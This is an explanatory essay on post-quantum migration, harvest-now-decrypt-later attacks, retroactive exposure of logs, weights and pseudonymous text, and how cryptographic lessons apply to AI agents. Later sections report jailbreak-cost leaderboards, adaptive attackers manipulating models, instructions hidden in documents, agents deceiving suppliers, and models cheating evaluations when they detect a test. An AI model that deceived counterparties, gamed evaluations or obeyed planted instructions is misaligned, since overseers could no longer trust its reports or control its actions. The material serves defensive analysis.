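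Forecasters' dates for very capable AI differ by about a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert.

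The disagreement between Patel and Erdil matters for safeguards that take perhaps three to ten years to replace, such as contracts between companies, certified hardware and international standards. It doesn't matter for a controller that the manufacturer installs in 2027 and keeps for 15 years, because the controller will still be opening gates in 2042, after both dates. It also doesn't matter for a certificate that expires in 30 days, because nobody needs a forecast to plan for that.

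### The case that people can adjust as they go

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed argument for expecting enough time to replace controls that fail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the slow adoption of those products by organisations. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore recommend resilience over drastic preparation for one imagined future. By resilience they mean many ordinary defences that people improve as evidence comes in.

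Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect far faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would probably soon max out most existing benchmarks, so rapidly rising scores don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two also conceded that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, but they doubt that this will happen soon.

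The argument works well for safeguards against the manufacturer's own agent. The agent can't misuse authority that nobody has given it, and the company decides when to raise the €10,000 limit. If the company raises it only after a year of clean records, the agent's authority grows at the pace the company chooses, however fast laboratories improve their models.

The argument from gradual diffusion works much less well for codebreaking. An attacker who can forge P-256 signatures doesn't have to redesign a factory or win over a cautious industry. One working program would be enough to attack everyone who still accepts them. Slow adoption even makes things worse, because organisations that take years to adopt a new technology also take years to replace an old algorithm, which lengthens y without changing z.

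Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that a forged signature causes a disaster only if no other safeguard stops it. Criminals also need time to turn a method into a business, and four years passed between the first MD5 collisions and the false certificate authority. A supplier that calls the manufacturer about unusual orders has some protection even on the day P-256 fails. Several layers of protection are therefore worth having, but they protect an order for 400 bearings better than the update channel for 5,000 controllers, where one accepted forgery may be enough to cause a disaster.

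### Whether AI also shortens migration

AI might shorten the migration time y as well as z. Much of any migration is the dull work of finding every place in old code that uses an algorithm, changing it and checking that nothing else has broken. Language models are good at this, and two companies have measured how much they help.

Google was running out of 32-bit identification numbers in its advertising software and had to switch to 64-bit ones. The task resembles making room for a longer signature, because programmers had reserved a fixed space for the numbers in thousands of places. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 such migrations, which three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model wrote about 69 per cent of the 93,574 edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand.

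Amazon reported a larger gain from upgrading old programs to a newer version of Java. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, said in August 2024 that an upgrade that had typically taken 50 developer-days now took a few hours. The company had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and its developers accepted 79 per cent of the generated changes without editing them.

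Both companies owned all the code and had extensive automatic tests, and neither project involved changing cryptography. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they used, so coding should now go faster, but the other stages of a migration limit how much time that saves. Suppose one of the manufacturer's suppliers needs 18 months: three to find its old algorithms, three to rewrite the code, six to test it with customers and six to wait for certified hardware. If AI halves the first two stages, the supplier still needs 15 months, and even eliminating them leaves 12.

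AI could also shorten the testing, for example by writing machine-checked proofs that the new code does the same as the old. It can't make a laboratory certify a chip sooner or send a technician to a warehouse. The supplier must also check that thousands of quick edits haven't introduced new flaws, which attackers with similar tools would find quickly. AI is helping to bring the attacks closer, too. Pappalardo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the programs behind their qubit estimate. On present evidence, AI shortens migration most for companies that were already quick, and hardly at all for the equipment that takes longest to migrate.

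### What would settle the dispute

Better measurements of warning time and migration time would help more than further forecasts. Cloudflare has promised to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to finish migrating their own systems by the end of June 2027. If they publish what remained unfinished at each deadline, and why, everyone else will have a realistic best-case figure for migration time. The pump manufacturer could measure its own migration time by asking ten suppliers to switch algorithms in a drill and timing the slowest.

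Pappalardo and colleagues propose a useful milestone for quantum computers, which is to run Shor's algorithm on a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem. This would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, so success would put nobody at new risk, but it would test every part of the attack on RSA. It wouldn't leave much time, because their design for breaking RSA-2048 needs only 3.4 times as many qubits, although those qubits would have to be far more stable. An organisation should wait for this signal only if it can finish the replacement within a year or two.

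AI codebreaking needs a similar series of graded tests. Researchers could give each new model the same set of weakened ciphers and small keys, such as HAWK-256 or AES with seven rounds, and publish how far it got and what it cost. After a few years, the results would show whether this ability rises smoothly enough to predict. CIRG has already asked AI companies for some of this information, including the attacks that failed. Researchers would have to replace old problems as their solutions entered the training data.

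Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and they know, or could work out by comparing notes, how much time passed between the two discoveries. That gap is the most informative number available, because it is a rough measure of how long a finder can expect to stay ahead of a well-equipped rival. If it was two months, even Cloudflare would be too slow to migrate in time. If it was two years, Cloudflare and the pump manufacturer's suppliers could finish, but the manufacturer's warehouse controllers couldn't.

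## What later capabilities can do to data and systems exposed today

If the pump manufacturer replaced all its algorithms tonight, anyone who copied its traffic last year would still have the copies, encrypted with last year's keys. Retroactive exposure is harm that a later capability makes possible through data or systems that someone obtained or published earlier. It is the best argument for building early. People who rely on replacement answer that most old data is worthless by the time anyone can read it. Who is right depends on what adversaries already have and how long it stays useful to them.

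### Harvest now, decrypt later

An adversary who harvests now and decrypts later stores encrypted data today in order to read it after a future break. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, ran the whole sequence against four common protocols. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the software to hand over the private keys that one would calculate. They then recovered the messages from the recordings every time. Against the purchasing agent, the attack would go like this:

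1. The adversary gains access to a cable, an internet provider or a data centre that carries the agent's traffic, and copies what passes. Neither company notices, because copying doesn't change the traffic.
2. It decides what to keep. The server's name usually travels unencrypted at the start of a connection, so the adversary can keep connections to the supplier's ordering system and discard films.
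3. It stores the encrypted order together with the opening messages, which contain both agents' public numbers. It has to keep these byte for byte, because the final keys depend on their fingerprint.
4. Years later, it calculates one agent's secret number from the matching public one.
5. It repeats the calculation that the agents did in 2026, obtains their shared key and reads the order.

Storage is the cheap part of collecting internet traffic. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that keeping 1 per cent of a year's global traffic costs about $1.1 billion a year at cloud prices, and keeping all of it about $107 billion. Tape would be cheaper. Their estimates exclude the substantial cost of getting access to the cables.

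Step 4 is a tighter limit because modern protocols create new secret numbers for every connection, so the adversary has to break each recording separately. Pappalardo and colleagues expect their quantum computer design to break about one key an hour. At that rate, a machine would break 8,760 connections in a year. The manufacturer's 10,000 agents would make more connections than that in a day if each opened just one. Older systems are more vulnerable. In one mode of TLS 1.2, the previous version of the web's security protocol, an adversary who breaks a server's RSA key can decrypt every recorded connection that relied on it.

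Defenders can add to the adversary's work by repeating the key exchange during a connection, which SSH, the protocol administrators use to control remote machines, allows. In tests by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, the most frequent setting split a 5-megabyte transfer into 37 pieces that each needed its own break, and added only about 2 per cent to the data. This does little to protect passwords, which usually travel in the first few kilobytes. It also helps only while each break takes substantial resources. If AI found a method that took a second on an ordinary computer, all 37 breaks would take 37 seconds.

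### Evidence that it is happening

In June the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* described such collection by adversaries as a risk. By December the NSA was stating it as fact, according to *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The agency is well placed to know, but it also wants people to upgrade their encryption, and outsiders can't check the claim. Tech Monitor found that many analysts say the threat is real, but few will say openly that anyone is carrying it out.

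The best documents on storing encrypted messages to decrypt later concern the United States itself. NSA's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2025) generally let the agency keep foreign communications that involve Americans for five years. If the messages are encrypted, the agency may keep them for as long as they are useful in codebreaking, and the five years start only once it has decrypted them. The procedures permit this storage but don't show how much the agency stores. American codebreakers did the same with encrypted Soviet cables, which they collected during the Second World War and kept working on until 1980. They could read some because the Soviets had issued duplicate pages of keys that were meant for a single use.

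Some states therefore almost certainly keep some encrypted traffic. Outsiders can only infer how much they keep and whose. An agency with scarce quantum computing time would be unlikely to start by decrypting orders for bearings, though it might want the design of a submarine pump. Because copying leaves no trace, a company has to base its plans on the value of its data rather than wait for signs of theft.

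Thieves also steal encrypted files from servers, which victims sometimes notice. Many data breach laws don't require a company to tell its customers if the stolen data was encrypted, but the law firm MoFo warns that such an incident could become notifiable later. Whether it does depends largely on how the company encrypted the files. AES-256 alone should hold, but some backup systems encrypt the AES key with RSA and store the encrypted key next to the data. A company that records exactly what the thieves took and which algorithms protected it will at least know whom to warn if the encryption is later broken.

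### Ledgers that anyone can copy

Owners publish some data themselves, so attackers don't have to intercept it. Thousands of computers hold the full transaction record of a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, and anyone may download a copy. Mascelli and Rodden (2025) argue in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that no upgrade can protect the privacy of data already on such a ledger.

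In an example from Mascelli and Rodden, in 2025 someone copies a ledger containing data that should stay private until 2035. The network moves to post-quantum cryptography in 2027, three years before the arrival of a quantum computer that can break the old algorithms. Its new records are safe, but the 2025 copy becomes readable in 2030, five years too soon. They find ways to limit theft and tampering. For example, users can move their coins to new kinds of address, or the network can agree on a new version of the ledger. But they find no complete remedy for the privacy of old transactions.

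Bitcoin is an awkward example for this argument. *Federal Reserve Researchers Warn of Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Privacy* (2025) points out that Bitcoin's cryptography signs transactions rather than encrypting them, and Mascelli and Rodden concede that openly visible data is not at risk. Someone who broke an old Bitcoin key could steal the coins but would learn little about who paid whom that the ledger doesn't already show. The argument fits ledgers designed for secrecy much better. Monero, for example, hides which of several possible coins a payment spends. Anyone who could calculate private keys from public ones could work out which coin was spent, even in payments made years ago.

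A company that wants a tamper-proof record of its agents' actions should publish only cryptographic hashes of its logs on a public ledger, not the encrypted logs themselves. It can never take published logs back, and a more capable system may later break their encryption.

### What a later forger can and can't do

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would defeat authentication as well as encryption, as the White House's migration memo notes, but the damage differs. An adversary who learns in 2034 to forge P-256 signatures can't go back and log in to the supplier's system in 2026, but could still:

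- produce an order for 40,000 bearings, date it March 2026 and sue over it
- issue a certificate in the manufacturer's name and show it to anyone who still trusts the old root key
- sign a malicious update for a warehouse controller whose chip still accepts P-256.

The forger needs nothing from 2026 except the manufacturer's public keys, which the manufacturer gave to everybody. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later".

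*Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) called stored traffic the main reason for adopting post-quantum algorithms. Replacing a key exchange protects only the traffic sent afterwards, whereas replacing a signature algorithm even one day before a quantum computer can break it prevents nearly all the damage. In March 2026, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* shifted priority to authentication and recommended that other engineering teams do the same. The danger to stored traffic hadn't shrunk, but the move to post-quantum signatures was now lagging.

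### Keeping old signatures believable

Old records are the exception, because a new algorithm protects only future orders. The manufacturer can protect old records by leaving a signed Merkle tree of them with an outside party, but a court has to be able to trust the date.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to make such dates trustworthy. A time-stamping service receives a document's fingerprint, adds the date and signs both. To show that it hasn't backdated anything, the service links each fingerprint to earlier ones and publishes the latest result where nobody can alter it without being noticed. From 1995, their company, Surety, printed that result every week in the *New York Times*.

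For the manufacturer's archive, the procedure has four steps:

1. It collects each order with its signature, the certificates needed to check it, and evidence that nobody had revoked them at the time. Without that evidence, a later reader can't tell whether the key was still valid.
2. It combines the fingerprints of all these bundles in a Merkle tree and has a time-stamping service sign the root with SLH-DSA.
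3. Before anyone can forge the service's signature, another service stamps the old time-stamp using a newer algorithm. This takes one short record, however many orders the tree covers.
4. If the hash function starts to weaken, the company has to read every order again and compute new fingerprints. It must finish before anyone can create a different order with an old fingerprint.

The IETF has had a standard for such chains of timestamps since 2007. With one, a judge in 2034 can reason that the order existed on the date of the first timestamp, that nobody could forge a P-256 signature at that time, and that a holder of the agent's key must therefore have signed it.

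After the December warnings, the second step of that reasoning is less certain. If somebody could already forge P-256 signatures in secret when the service applied the stamp, the stamped order could itself be a forgery. An earlier stamp is therefore stronger evidence that an order is genuine. Stamping costs very little and discloses only fingerprints, so the manufacturer has no good reason to wait for the rest of its migration.

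### Stored agent traffic and logs

AI adds cases that don't require breaking encryption. In these cases, data or a system has already left its owner's control, and a later model can do more with it than anyone could when it was first exposed.

"Harvest now, decrypt later" applies directly to encrypted agent traffic, which an attacker can record today and decrypt when capabilities improve. Agents also send things that people rarely type into a web page, such as API keys, full stock lists and instructions about how far to bargain. A short-lived permit will have expired by the time someone decrypts the traffic in 2034, but an API key that nobody has changed since 2026 will still open the same service, so an attacker can use the old recording to break in.

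Logs and memories are a looser match, because a thief can search them for passwords on the first day, whereas encrypted data is useless until the break. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that search records of past episodes and a long-term store as they work. Such records do leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries that included chats and secret keys. If the manufacturer's agents log 50,000 actions a day, a thief would have about 18 million entries from one year. A person who read one every ten seconds would need about 25 working years to finish, but a language model can read them all and work out which suppliers the manufacturer can't do without.

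### Stolen and published weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once outsiders have them. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights online, and Meta sent takedown requests but couldn't retrieve the copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were deliberately released to the public, so they can't be recalled either.

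People get better at using a model even if its weights never change. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) compared methods such as better prompting and giving a model tools. Most of the methods improved results by as much as training with more than five times the computing power, and some matched training with 20 times as much. A model that passes a test for dangerous abilities at release may therefore fail the same test two years later.

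Stolen model weights are useful to a thief immediately, but they lose most of their value as better models appear. Few people would bother to steal the first LLaMA now. Dangerous knowledge in a model stays useful for longer. A model that can help someone make a known biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2036, on cheaper hardware. Developers who release weights should therefore judge the risk by what people may later be able to do with them, leaving a wide margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

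Attackers can also harvest encrypted weights in the ordinary way, when a company moves them between data centres. Storing a one-terabyte model costs about $12 a year at the cloud prices that Blanco-Romero and colleagues used, but the model would probably be obsolete before a quantum computer could decrypt it.

### Old software and new flaw-finders

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. Experts and automated tools had examined both programs many times. At the time of the announcement, developers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing.

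Like the weaknesses in cryptography that "have always existed", these flaws have been in the code since it was published, and people now have better tools for finding them. Installing an update removes the danger completely, even 27 years late, and defenders can run the same model on their own code before attackers do. They have no comparable fix for encrypted data that someone else has already recorded.

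If a controller can't take updates, an attacker can buy one second-hand, extract its software and give that software to each new model until one finds a way in. The manufacturer can't fix the flaw, but it can still decide what the controller is connected to. A gateway in front of the controller, or a mechanical lock on the loading gate, limits what an attacker gains from any flaw.

### Text that leads back to its author

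People have published enormous amounts of text under false names, assuming nobody would take the trouble to identify them. Researchers have shown for years that names are easier to recover than people expect. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Eight ratings with approximate dates, even if two were wrong, were enough to single out 99 per cent of the customers. That attack needed tables of films and dates, but language models can work from ordinary prose.

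In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked models to guess facts such as home town, age and income from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. AI agents with web access were soon able to find names as well. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, with identifying details removed. Within weeks, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University used widely available AI tools to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, and in some cases to one person.

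*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, is the most systematic experiment. Their agent tried to name 338 users of the forum Hacker News after the researchers removed obvious identifiers. It named about two-thirds correctly, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. In a second set of tests, a model picked out clues from each profile, searched a large collection for similar people and compared the best candidates. With about nine in ten matches correct, it matched up to 68 per cent of profiles, while the best method without language models matched almost none.

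The Hacker News users had all linked their profiles to their real names at some point, so the researchers could check the answers. More cautious people are probably harder to identify. Even so, this is the AI case most like stored encrypted data. The protection was adequate when the user posted, a later tool removes it, and the user can't retrieve the copies. Unlike decryption, the tool sometimes gives a wrong answer, as it did for one name in ten. An employer or a secret police force that acts on such a list will also punish people who didn't write the posts.

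### Long logs or short ones

Auditors of AI agents want complete logs kept for years. Forty orders of €9,900, for example, look suspicious only to someone who can see all of them. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but tax and commercial law often require companies to keep records of their orders for much longer. Complete logs that go back years are also more useful to a thief.

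In May 2025, in a copyright case involving the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep new chats ended in September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The court also restricts who may see those chats, which will probably protect users for longer than removing the identifying details will.

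Later capabilities also help auditors. A monitoring model in 2030 may detect that an agent was slowly misleading suppliers in 2026, even though no reviewer could see it at the time. This is possible only if the manufacturer has kept the conversations. Deleting them protects the company's secrets but also destroys the evidence of the agent's deception.

Each of the usual remedies gives something up:

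| Remedy | What it prevents | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting logs after a set period | Theft of entries that no longer exist | Any investigation that starts later |
| Short-lived keys | One stolen key opening years of records | Simplicity, because staff have to manage many keys |
| Storing names and contents separately | One intruder getting both | Speed, because auditors need access to both stores |
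| Keeping only hashes | Anyone reading the contents | The contents, unless someone else has kept a copy |

Deleting data doesn't remove copies that a thief already has. Some companies delete data by destroying the key that encrypts it, which works only as long as the encryption holds. If a company had encrypted a log's key with RSA, the log may become readable again once RSA is broken. Short-lived keys help against theft, but like the SSH trick, they fail if the algorithm becomes easy to break, because an attacker can then break all of them. Storing people's identities separately from their data is becoming less useful as models get better at identifying people from the data alone.

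Hashing a record may not hide it if its contents are easy to guess. If the manufacturer keeps only the hash of "400 bearings", an intruder can compute the hashes of 1 to 10,000 bearings and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep that number with the original. The hash can then prove that a record someone produces is genuine, but it can't replace a missing one. In April, Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of unfixed flaws so that it could later prove what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

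The sensible compromise is to keep different parts of a log for different lengths of time. The manufacturer could keep amounts, suppliers, permits and approvals for as long as the law requires, and cryptographic fingerprints of everything indefinitely. It could delete routine conversations after six months, except for a random sample and anything a monitor flagged, which it would keep for later review. It would encrypt all of this with AES-256 and never use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to send the keys. Some slow frauds would go undetected because their evidence lies in conversations that looked routine. A company whose agents handle medicines or weapons should keep more of its logs and accept the greater risk of theft.

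### Harms that people can still prevent

Nobody can now protect published model weights, archived pseudonymous text, the hidden details on a copied ledger, or traffic that an adversary recorded under a classical key exchange. The loss is probably small for most companies, since few of today's orders will interest anyone in 2034, but it may be very large for medical records, informants' names and weapon designs, and it grows every day that these are sent under the old algorithms. The case for building early is therefore strongest for key exchange that protects long-lived secrets. Organisations can act on this now because ML-KEM is already available in ordinary software.

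Forgery is still almost entirely preventable. The manufacturer can timestamp its archive this month and get its suppliers to stop accepting P-256 signatures over the next year and a half. Until it replaces the controllers, it can limit what a forged command can do. Defenders can also prevent attacks on software that takes updates if they find the flaws first.

A company can sometimes make data worthless to an attacker who has already recorded it. If the company replaces every long-lived password and API key that has ever been sent over an elliptic-curve connection, the ones in the recording will no longer work when someone decrypts it. This doesn't help with information the company can't change, such as a patient's diagnosis or the shape of a pump.

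## How far the post-quantum experience applies to AI agents

Most of the advice about agility, migration time and recorded traffic comes from cryptography, and people disagree about how much of it applies to AI agents. Replacing an API key is easy because everyone knows what a good new one looks like, but the pump manufacturer doesn't know what a good replacement looks like for a monitoring model that has stopped detecting fraud. The research organisation RAND has compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering because people already use such comparisons to justify proposals for governing AI, and a poor comparison could lead to poor rules.

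### What the two problems share

After 1994, cryptographers knew what a large quantum computer would break but not when anyone would build one. An organisation could reasonably decide each year to wait another. Companies that use agents are in a similar position, since most people expect agents to become much more capable but forecasts of when differ by a decade.

Replacement is also slow for organisational reasons. The World Economic Forum (2026) finds that organisations often understand a risk long before they act on it, because their governance is fragmented and nobody is clearly responsible for the problem. A company also can't finish the work alone. The manufacturer's new signatures protect it only once its suppliers refuse the old ones. Similarly, its spending limits don't restrain its suppliers' agents.

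The people who decide to wait are often not the ones harmed by the delay. A patient doesn't choose the algorithm that protects a hospital's records, and the gym customer whom an AI assistant removed from a waiting list had never agreed to deal with one. Organisations that suffer only part of the harm from delay will tend to delay too long, which is a good reason for governments to set deadlines for both post-quantum cryptography and AI agents. This part of the comparison is hard to dispute because it depends on how organisations behave, not on how an attack works.

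### An attack that nobody can write down

Once Shor's algorithm was known, designers could check whether a new cryptographic scheme contained the kind of repeating pattern it finds, but nobody can check a monitoring model against the methods an agent will use in 2030.

NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) proved that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every prompt. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST concludes that developers should replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* points out that NIST doesn't conclude that AI systems can't be secured.

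The proof is less alarming than it sounds because it doesn't show how hard it is to find the successful prompt. Every AES-encrypted file also has a key that opens it, but people rely on AES because finding that key would take far too long.

Knowing Shor's algorithm also helped cryptographers less than the comparison with AI agents suggests. SIKE and Rainbow were designed to resist it, but ordinary computers were enough to break both. The November attack on structured lattices was a quantum algorithm that the designers of ML-KEM had not foreseen. Cryptographers still had some advantage, because they knew one future attack exactly, while people who defend agents know only past attacks and have to guess at all the future ones.

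### The missing measure of strength

Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of the best known attack. They can define a break precisely enough to bet on it. daily.dev's *A long bet between Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda* describes a wager on whether ML-KEM-768 or the elliptic-curve method X25519 will break first, by the end of 2040. Green expects advances against lattices to come first, while Valsorda expects quantum computers to. The stake is a $5,000 donation to charity, and the terms name the arbiters and exclude implementation bugs.

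Nobody could yet draw up such a bet about a monitoring model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that the security problems of language models are much harder to define than those of earlier systems. Researchers used to study tiny, bounded changes to an image, a problem they still haven't solved, whereas an attacker can send a language model any text at all.

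In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to randomness. Conventional security relies on components that behave the same way every time, whereas a language model may answer the same prompt differently. If a monitor stops 99 per cent of forbidden actions and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, while 100 guesses at a 128-bit key have practically no chance of success.

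Several groups have looked for a substitute for bits. AI Village's *AI Cyber League* proposes the expected time until attackers find a reliable way round a defence. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure security in money instead. They collected 67 techniques for jailbreaking (getting a model to help with requests it should refuse) and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

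| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |

A price is useful because it lets buyers compare products. But $278 is less than five times $58, a difference of little more than two bits, and the price depends heavily on who is attacking. Expert guidance raised the hit rate against Grok from 6 to 77 per cent without any change to the model. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers.

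Attackers succeed much more often when they can adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested whether AI attackers could manipulate three leading models in 21 scenarios. Against each model, the attackers succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but 8 to 17 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, depending on the model. The success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

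Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to trust their original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacks' success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. The paragraph stopped every forged change to a reviewer's score but did nothing to prevent models from leaking a password, a difference that a single figure for a model's strength would hide.

Cryptographers can estimate roughly how much protection a longer key adds against known attacks, although these estimates can change. The estimate for HAWK-256 fell from 64 bits of security to 38 in one summer. For AI agents, nobody knows even roughly how much protection a monitor twice the size would add. This is the most serious gap in the comparison, because a company can't plan a safety margin without a way to measure protection.

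It also helps explain why many AI safeguards have no agreed successor. Engineers could choose ML-KEM to replace X25519 because they had a common way to compare key exchanges. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) argues that guardrails which judge the meaning of a request can't provide a verifiable minimum level of safety. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) tries to supply the missing definitions by adapting the games used in cryptographic proofs. One game tests whether an agent does its job when nobody interferes, and the other tests whether an attacker can make it misbehave. Such definitions are necessary, but cryptographers also have hard problems to base their proofs on. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on a language model may be impossible. They recommend relying on ordinary, predictable software around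 the model wherever possible, as the manufacturer does with its weekly spending gateway.

One lesson from cryptography holds even without a measure, namely that attackers look for the weakest defense. A forger attacks the weakest algorithm that a supplier still accepts, and Timm and colleagues expect terrorists to try another model if one refuses them. Experts had found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 had none, but it had as many as Grok 4.3 or more in the other four areas. Average improvement across the industry is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get.

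### An adversary inside the system

A quantum computer attacks the purchasing agent's traffic from outside, but the agent itself works behind the defences with genuine keys and has to read documents from strangers to do its job. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked to summarise a software problem, discovers that the problem depends on another one and summarises both. This initiative is useful, but an attacker can exploit it by hiding an instruction in a document. The agent's permissions are also hard to fix in advance, because they depend on a task that the user describes in a sentence and may change a minute later.

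AI now also helps to write and check the safeguards. Software checked the proofs in Anthropic's lattice papers, but somebody also had to confirm that the formal statements matched the papers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had done so when the papers came out. CIRG used AI models to optimise the lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Models can behave differently when they detect a test. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, uses AI tools to find models that cheat on evaluations.

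Cryptographers have dealt with untrustworthy insiders before. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The next year, two researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a way to predict its output. NIST announced its removal in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had done so. The usual protection is to have designers explain where their constants come from and let outsiders attack the result in public.

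A company can treat work by AI in the same way, by insisting on machine-checked proofs and never letting a model approve a safeguard that the model wrote. These precautions work well for code but don't help much with judgements that nobody can prove, such as whether a supplier's offer is reasonable. For those, the company has to limit how much it can lose from any one judgement.

### A capability that keeps rising

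Size alone won't enable a quantum computer to break ML-KEM. An organisation that has stopped using RSA and elliptic curves is permanently protected from Shor's algorithm. The IEEE Computer Society's migration plan therefore has an end, with embedded devices and some hardware security modules finishing between 2033 and 2035.

Preparing for AI has no such end. Suppose the manufacturer needs nine months to choose, test and install a monitor, and its agents move to a new model every four months. By the time the monitor is running, the agents will have changed models twice.

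The post-quantum migration has an end date, but NIST expects further transitions after it, and the lattice results make another one more likely. People have replaced major cryptographic algorithms every decade or two, so they could treat each replacement as a project, and many of them moved on to other work afterwards. Safeguards for AI agents need revision more often, about as often as the models change. A company should therefore budget for this work every year and favour safeguards that don't depend on outwitting the agent, such as a low spending limit.

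### What defenders gain

AI strengthens defenders too, whereas quantum computers will do almost nothing to protect against quantum attacks. The World Economic Forum notes that AI can help defenders test and harden post-quantum software much faster, though attackers will use it to look for the same weaknesses. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that sort alarms, gather related records and begin to contain an intrusion. Without such agents, many organisations would leave this work undone because of a worldwide shortage of security staff, which Lazer and colleagues put at nearly four million.

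The best public test of AI for defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that in the final the systems found 54 planted flaws, repaired 43 of them and also found 18 real ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of the challenge, draws lessons from the final for people building such systems or organising later contests.

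AI's attacks on cryptography can also help defenders. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because cryptographers are still choosing replacements. The HAWK attack used well-known techniques, which the AI applied more thoroughly than people had. Green finds that checking results is now the bottleneck, since models produce more false discoveries than real ones.

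AI might one day design the replacements too. Participants in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (February 2023), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, wondered whether a future ChatGPT could invent ciphers that only brute force would break. But confidence in a new cipher still comes from years of failed attempts to break it. AI can make those attempts much more thorough, though people would then have to trust that the AI had tried hard and reported everything it found.

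### How the two cases merged in 2026

*Governable AI* (2025) proposed controlling AI with cryptography because cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, provided that nobody leaks the keys and the hardness assumptions remain valid. It concluded that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break such a system only by trying every key. The hardness assumptions now look much less dependable. Disproving one takes intelligence, and in 2026 AI systems refuted one famous hypothesis, weakened confidence in another and found undisclosed flaws in cryptography that protects the internet.

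By May 2026, Harry was treating quantum computing and AI as converging threats in *Securing the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* now includes the question "Can AI break encryption?"

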